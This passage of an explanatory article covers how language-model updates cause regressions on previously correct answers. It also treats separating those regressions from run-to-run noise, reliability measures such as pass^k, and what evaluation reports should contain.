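Yu and colleagues describe some of these figures as shares of the older model's correct grades, but they must be shares of all grades, because the difference between 21.8% and 6.7% is 15.1 points, which matches the accuracy gap between the two Llama models. The Llama update lost about 29% of the grades that the old model got right, and the GPT update lost nearly half.

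The same arithmetic explains why going back to Llama 3 appears to cause so much regress. A passage that only Llama 3.1 grades correctly counts as progress when upgrading and as regress when downgrading, so the 21.8% is the progress from the original update. It isn't evidence of a separate danger in downgrading, though it should interest anyone considering an older model for its lower price.

GPT-5 Mini's lower agreement with human grades seems to come more from a change in grading standards than from a weaker ability to recognise relevant passages. On the 2019 test data, its exact agreement with the human grades was 35.6%, against 55.8% for GPT-4o Mini, but its correlation with them was only slightly lower (0.56 against 0.61). This suggests that a revised prompt might recover much of the loss, although the change is still a problem for teams whose software depends on the exact grade.

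Yu and colleagues also tried a more elaborate prompt, in which the model rates how well a passage answers a fixed list of questions. It did not reliably reduce regress, which fell from 28.0% to 11.5% for the GPT switch but rose from 4.8% to 11.5% for the switch from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to stay on a fixed version. Some providers let developers request a dated version of a model, such as GPT-4o 2024-05-13, which Eureka tested, so that the model doesn't change without warning. However, developers who do this miss the improvements in later versions.

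Before switching versions, a developer can run both on a regression test set (prompts from the application with known good answers) and look at every negative flip. Yu and colleagues recommend rechecking prompts against human judgements at each update. This takes work, and small test sets can miss regressions. If an update breaks 2% of cases, a random set of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of the broken cases (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36). With 200 cases, the chance falls to about 2%.

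Developers who train their own models can penalise regress directly. Bansal and colleagues replaced the usual training loss L, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, with

L꜀ = L + λD

Here D is the same loss, counted only on examples that the old version got right, and λ sets how much extra weight those examples get. In tests on predicting reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, the extra weight could make updates somewhat more compatible with little drop in accuracy. Increasing compatibility further reduced accuracy more.

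Echterhoff and colleagues' method for language models uses adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for one task. After an update, they train a new adapter on the task's examples. The training pulls the adapted model towards the new version's predictions wherever it predicts the correct next token, and towards the old version's wherever it doesn't.

When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of language understanding, the method cut regress from 10.3% to 6.1% of all examples, a reduction of about 40%. Part of this reduction came from accuracy rising from 72.9% to 79.5%, which meant 24% fewer errors of any kind and so fewer opportunities for a flip. The method reduced regress much less when the new version was far more accurate than the old one. For Microsoft's small Phi models on HellaSwag, it cut regress by only 5% in one update and slightly increased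 it in another. The method also requires access to the model's weights, separate training for every task and an unchanged vocabulary of tokens. The vocabulary requirement rules out updates such as Llama 2 to Llama 3.

Another option is to keep both versions running and send risky queries to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried to identify these queries from the new version's confidence, or from differences between the probabilities the two versions assign to the same text. They sent the riskiest 10% to the old version. In the best of the three cases they report, the Gemma update on HumanEval, this repaired 5 of 17 negative flips and raised the score by 1.8 points, or three problems out of 164. In the other two cases, comparing the versions caught 27% and 31% of the flips but didn't raise accuracy, because the old version also failed on questions the new one could answer. Sheng and Lu chose the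 signals after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance would probably do worse.

Developers can no longer route queries to an old model or stay on a fixed version once the provider withdraws it. Balachandran and colleagues ran into this problem during their 2025 study of reasoning. Google began to retire Gemini 2.0 Pro when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and the team had to stop testing the older model on two benchmarks after four of the five planned runs. The older model was an experimental version less than two months old, so its users had less reason than most to expect it to last. Developers who use an open-weight model can avoid the problem by keeping their own copy.

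## Separating regressions from noise and measuring reliability

A model whose answers vary between runs will appear to regress even if nobody has updated it. If it answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that it is right in one run and wrong in the next is p(1 − p), or 9% when p is 0.9. A developer who ran the same model twice and treated the second run as a new version would see regress on some questions and about as much progress on others. To judge a real update, the developer needs to know how much regress appears without one.

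### Eureka's missing baseline

Eureka's disagreement rates are enough to estimate it. Three runs agree if they are all right (p³) or all wrong ((1 − p)³), so the chance that they disagree is

1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

The disagreement rate is three times the self-regress. This holds for each question, so it also holds for the average over any mix of easy and hard questions. On MMMU, a third of the disagreement rate is 8.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.6% for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.8% for Claude 3 Opus.

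Balachandran and colleagues name randomness as one possible cause of regress, but they did not subtract a baseline for it. For the Claude update, they reported regress of 5% to 15%, depending on the discipline. Noise of about 2% can't fully explain these figures, though it could account for a good part of the 5%. With that much noise, we can infer very little from a difference of a point or two in regress between disciplines.

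The baseline is uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's disagreement rate rests on ten questions out of 150, so its true self-regress could plausibly be from 1% to 4%. The disciplines average only 150 questions each, and the model may be less stable in some than in others. The estimate is also slightly too high if some answers switched between wrong and invalid, because those switches count as disagreement but not as regress.

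Agents seem to have a much higher baseline. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation of a single run's score was more than 1.5 points. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so if their results vary independently, the average self-regress must be at least 0.015² × 500, or about 11%.

Subtracting a baseline is only a rough correction, because an update changes the noise too. If an update raises a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to 90%, a single pair of runs will still show a regression 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.1). A drop from 90% to 70% will show up as a regression only 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3). Finding out how an update affected a particular question therefore requires asking it many times.

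### Asking every question many times

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a method from clinical psychology to separate regressions from noise. The Reliable Change Index tests whether a patient's score has changed more than measurement error would explain. It divides the change by the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and a result beyond ±1.96 counts as a reliable change. Cacioli applied the index to benchmark questions instead of patients, comparing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3. Each of these four small open models answered 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times at temperature 0.7.

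The average score rose by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen, but accuracy changed reliably on 21% of questions for Llama and 28% for Qwen, with nearly as many getting worse as getting better. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics and better in law, economics and psychology, while Qwen 3 got worse only in law. Many changes were too large to be noise. On half of Qwen's changed questions, the share of correct answers rose or fell by at least 90 percentage points.

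Single runs did not detect these changes reliably. Cacioli compared the Llama results with one run per model at temperature zero. Of the 329 questions that flipped between these single runs, 25% had not reliably changed. The single runs also missed 42% of the 425 questions that had reliably changed.

However, the index counts too many shifts as reliable on questions of middling difficulty. It applies one average error to every question, and that average is low because the models were always right or always wrong on most questions. By the paper's thresholds, a shift of two answers in ten counts as reliable. If a model gets a question right half the time, a shift at least that large would appear in about half of all comparisons even if the model hadn't changed.

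Cacioli also compared the counts with what shuffled version labels would produce, and Qwen's 254 deteriorations did not exceed the chance limit of 299. This check probably can't show that Qwen's regressions are noise. The figures fit a procedure that swaps the two versions' complete sets of ten answers to a question, which randomises the direction of each change but not its size. About half of Qwen's 560 changes would then count as deteriorations whatever caused them, and 280 plus a normal margin for chance is 299. The Llama check is even harder to interpret because the paper reports 591 changed questions for it but 426 elsewhere.

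Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied commercial models with more runs and a stricter test. They ran each of 900 questions 50 times on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The questions came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following instructions). They counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a significance test corrected for the number of questions tested.

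| Update | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 → 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
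| | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu tested what noise alone would produce by pooling the 100 answers that two models gave to each question, randomly splitting them into two groups of 50, and repeating the whole analysis. They did this 1,000 times, and in at least 95% of the reshuffles no question qualified as changed. Unlike Cacioli's, this permutation test shows that the regressions as a group are real. A few individual regressions may still be false, because the significance test allows up to about one false alarm in 20.

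Xu and Wu then picked one of the 50 answers at random for each model and question, to imitate an ordinary evaluation. Across the nine comparisons, 175 questions flipped from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and eight were questions on which the newer model had reliably improved. The other 115 of the 202 reliable regressions did not show up as flips. A developer who inspects every negative flip after one run of each version will therefore waste about half the effort and miss most of the reliable regressions.

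The percentages in the table would be lower on many other benchmarks, because Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. They rejected IFEval and MMLU-Pro for having too few such questions. They queried the three models one after another over two weeks, so a change in OpenAI's service during that time would look like a difference between versions.

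Some of the regression depends on how strictly answers are scored. IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that forgives small deviations in format. The score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol under the strict rule, but by only 0.04 under the loose one. A person reading the answers would hardly notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format could break.

### A function that failed the next day

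Regressions are harder to tell from noise when the model's name stays the same. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) asked several Claude models to write short programs. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers took this as a sign that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure.

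That is possible. They cite a 2025 Anthropic report on three bugs that had degraded Claude Sonnet 4 with no change to the model's name. One of the bugs misrouted up to 16% of requests. But they also concede that normal randomness can look like drift. They used the web interface, where they could not control the temperature, and ran each of their 25 prompts only three to five times.

If Sonnet 4 wrote a faulty function 5% of the time on each prompt, the chance of a pass followed by a failure would be 4.75% per prompt, so we should expect about one such case across 25 prompts even with no change in the model. Five passes out of five on the first day and five failures out of five on the second would be much stronger evidence of a change, because chance would produce that split only once in 252 times. The paper does not report how many runs failed, so ordinary non-determinism remains the simpler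 explanation.

### Average accuracy and pass^k

A steady system that always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and an erratic one that solves each task 80% of the time both average 80%. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k, which distinguishes them by counting only tasks solved in all k runs. For k = 5, the steady system scores 80% and the erratic one scores 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

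If a system succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the τ-bench estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For 16 successes in 20 runs and k = 5, this gives 4,368 / 15,504, or 28%. Raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives 33%. That method overestimates on average, because an observed rate that is too high raises the result more than one that is equally too low reduces it. These estimates need many runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, runs each of its 507 tasks 20 times.

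Small numbers of runs are as misleading here as they were for Eureka's disagreement rates. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a system that succeeds in every run has an estimated standard error of zero. But five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and 20 successes in 20 runs with a rate as low as 86%.

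Runs may also be less independent than the formula assumes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that they can share hidden conditions, such as the state of a cache. If a service works perfectly on four days out of five and fails completely on the fifth, someone who does all five runs on a good day will see no failures and conclude that the service is flawless. Spreading the runs over several days makes this mistake less likely.

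### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

The broadest study of the gap is Princeton University's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 agents built on models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web research and file handling, and at each of the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors.

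The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency measures whether an agent's outcomes, actions and costs stay the same between runs. Robustness measures whether the agent copes with technical faults, changed data formats and rephrased instructions. Predictability measures whether its stated confidence matches its results.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but reliability improved only slightly. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, although the newest models were generally more accurate.

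Part of the contrast arises because most agents were already near the maximum for robustness, so a third of the score had little room to rise. The agents also ran at different temperatures. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't accept the setting and ran at their defaults. Many of the newer agents use reasoning models, so their runs included deliberate randomness that the older agents' runs did not. The comparison between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.5 is better evidence than the overall trend because both are reasoning models.

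Consistency of outcomes has a further complication, which is visible in its formula. For a task that an agent solves in a share p of its runs, the score is

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p)

Outcome consistency is one minus four times the self-regress. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all outcomes match, 0.36 if they split 4–1 and 0.04 if they split 3–2. An agent that always fails scores 1, so very weak agents look consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that solves half of its tasks has 0.55. An agent that improves from solving almost nothing to solving half of its tasks may well become less consistent.

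The formula corrects a mistake in the preprint that four readers reported. The original version divided the variance between runs by p(1 − p), the largest variance possible at success rate p, and subtracted the result from 1. Pass/fail results always have that variance, so with the standard correction for small samples, the ratio was 1.25 for every task with mixed outcomes. The software then raised the resulting score of −0.25 to zero. A 4–1 split therefore scored no better than a 3–2 split, and the measure amounted to the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

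Princeton attributes the error to the small-sample correction. Removing only that correction would have made the ratio exactly 1 and left every task with mixed results at a score of zero. The new formula works because it also divides by 0.25, the largest variance a pass/fail task can have.

### Whether determinism is desirable

Balachandran and colleagues call determinism desirable because it gives users a consistent experience and makes evaluations reproducible. But a model can be consistently wrong, as Akimitsu's economics problems and Eureka's results both show. Claude 3 Opus never varied on GeoMeter but was right on 29% of the sample, and Llava 1.6 34B never varied on MMMU but was right on half.

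Variation can help when results are easy to check. If a program can test each answer, the erratic system from the earlier example will solve 99.97% of tasks within five attempts (1 − 0.2⁵), while the steady one stays at 80%. Without such a check, the steady system is usually the better choice, because its operator can learn which tasks it fails and give those to people. Some actions, such as issuing an airline refund, also can't be repeated to select the best attempt. Rabanser and colleagues add that variety is part of the purpose of a brainstorming tool.

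Researchers have a separate reason to be wary of temperature zero, which is that it can make an evaluation less informative. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the fact that a score depends both on which questions are in the test and on how the model happens to answer them. If the model answers n questions K times each, the variance of its average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

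Here x is the model's chance of getting a question right, Var(x) is how much that chance varies between questions, and E[σ²] is the average run-to-run variance on a question. Extra runs reduce only the second term.

Miller gives the example of a true/false test on which the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is 1/12 and the run-to-run variance, E[σ²], is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below becomes 0. The run-to-run variance disappears, but Var(x) triples to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is therefore 1/4 at either setting. Averaging repeated runs can reduce it towards 1/12 at the normal temperature, but not at temperature zero, where every run gives the same answers.

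Temperature zero can also shift the score. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its true average is 2/3, but it scores 3/4 at temperature zero. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature except to study the model at the new setting. A developer whose product runs at temperature zero should still test it there.

Repeated runs also have limits. In the true/false example, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a statistical model in which going from one run to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. The paper also points out that reproducible answers don't guarantee that a test measures what it is supposed to.

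### What a report of progress should contain

A reader can judge a claim that a new model is better, and safe to switch to, only if the report gives:

- **The conditions.** These include the exact model versions, the dates of the runs, the prompts, the scoring rule, and the temperature or reasoning effort that the service actually applied. Runs of the old and new versions should alternate, so that a change in the service affects both.
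- **The uncertainty of the difference.** Both models should answer the same questions, and the standard error should come from the question-by-question differences, which are usually less noisy than two separate averages. Questions that belong together, such as several about one passage, need a further adjustment. Miller found that ignoring this could make the error look three times too small.
- **Enough questions to detect the claimed gain.** In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 questions if there is no run-to-run noise. With one run per model and the noise from the true/false example, it takes almost 3,900.
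- **Progress and regress next to a noise baseline.** The cheapest baseline is a second run of the old version. Anyone who wants to name the particular questions that got worse needs many runs of each, and a permutation test like the one that Xu and Wu used. Both figures should also appear by category, since a loss in physics matters little to a law firm.
- **Reliability at a stated k.** The right k depends on the use. A coding assistant whose user reviews every suggestion may need only a good average, while an agent that handles refunds unattended should have a high pass^k for a large k, from runs spread over several days.
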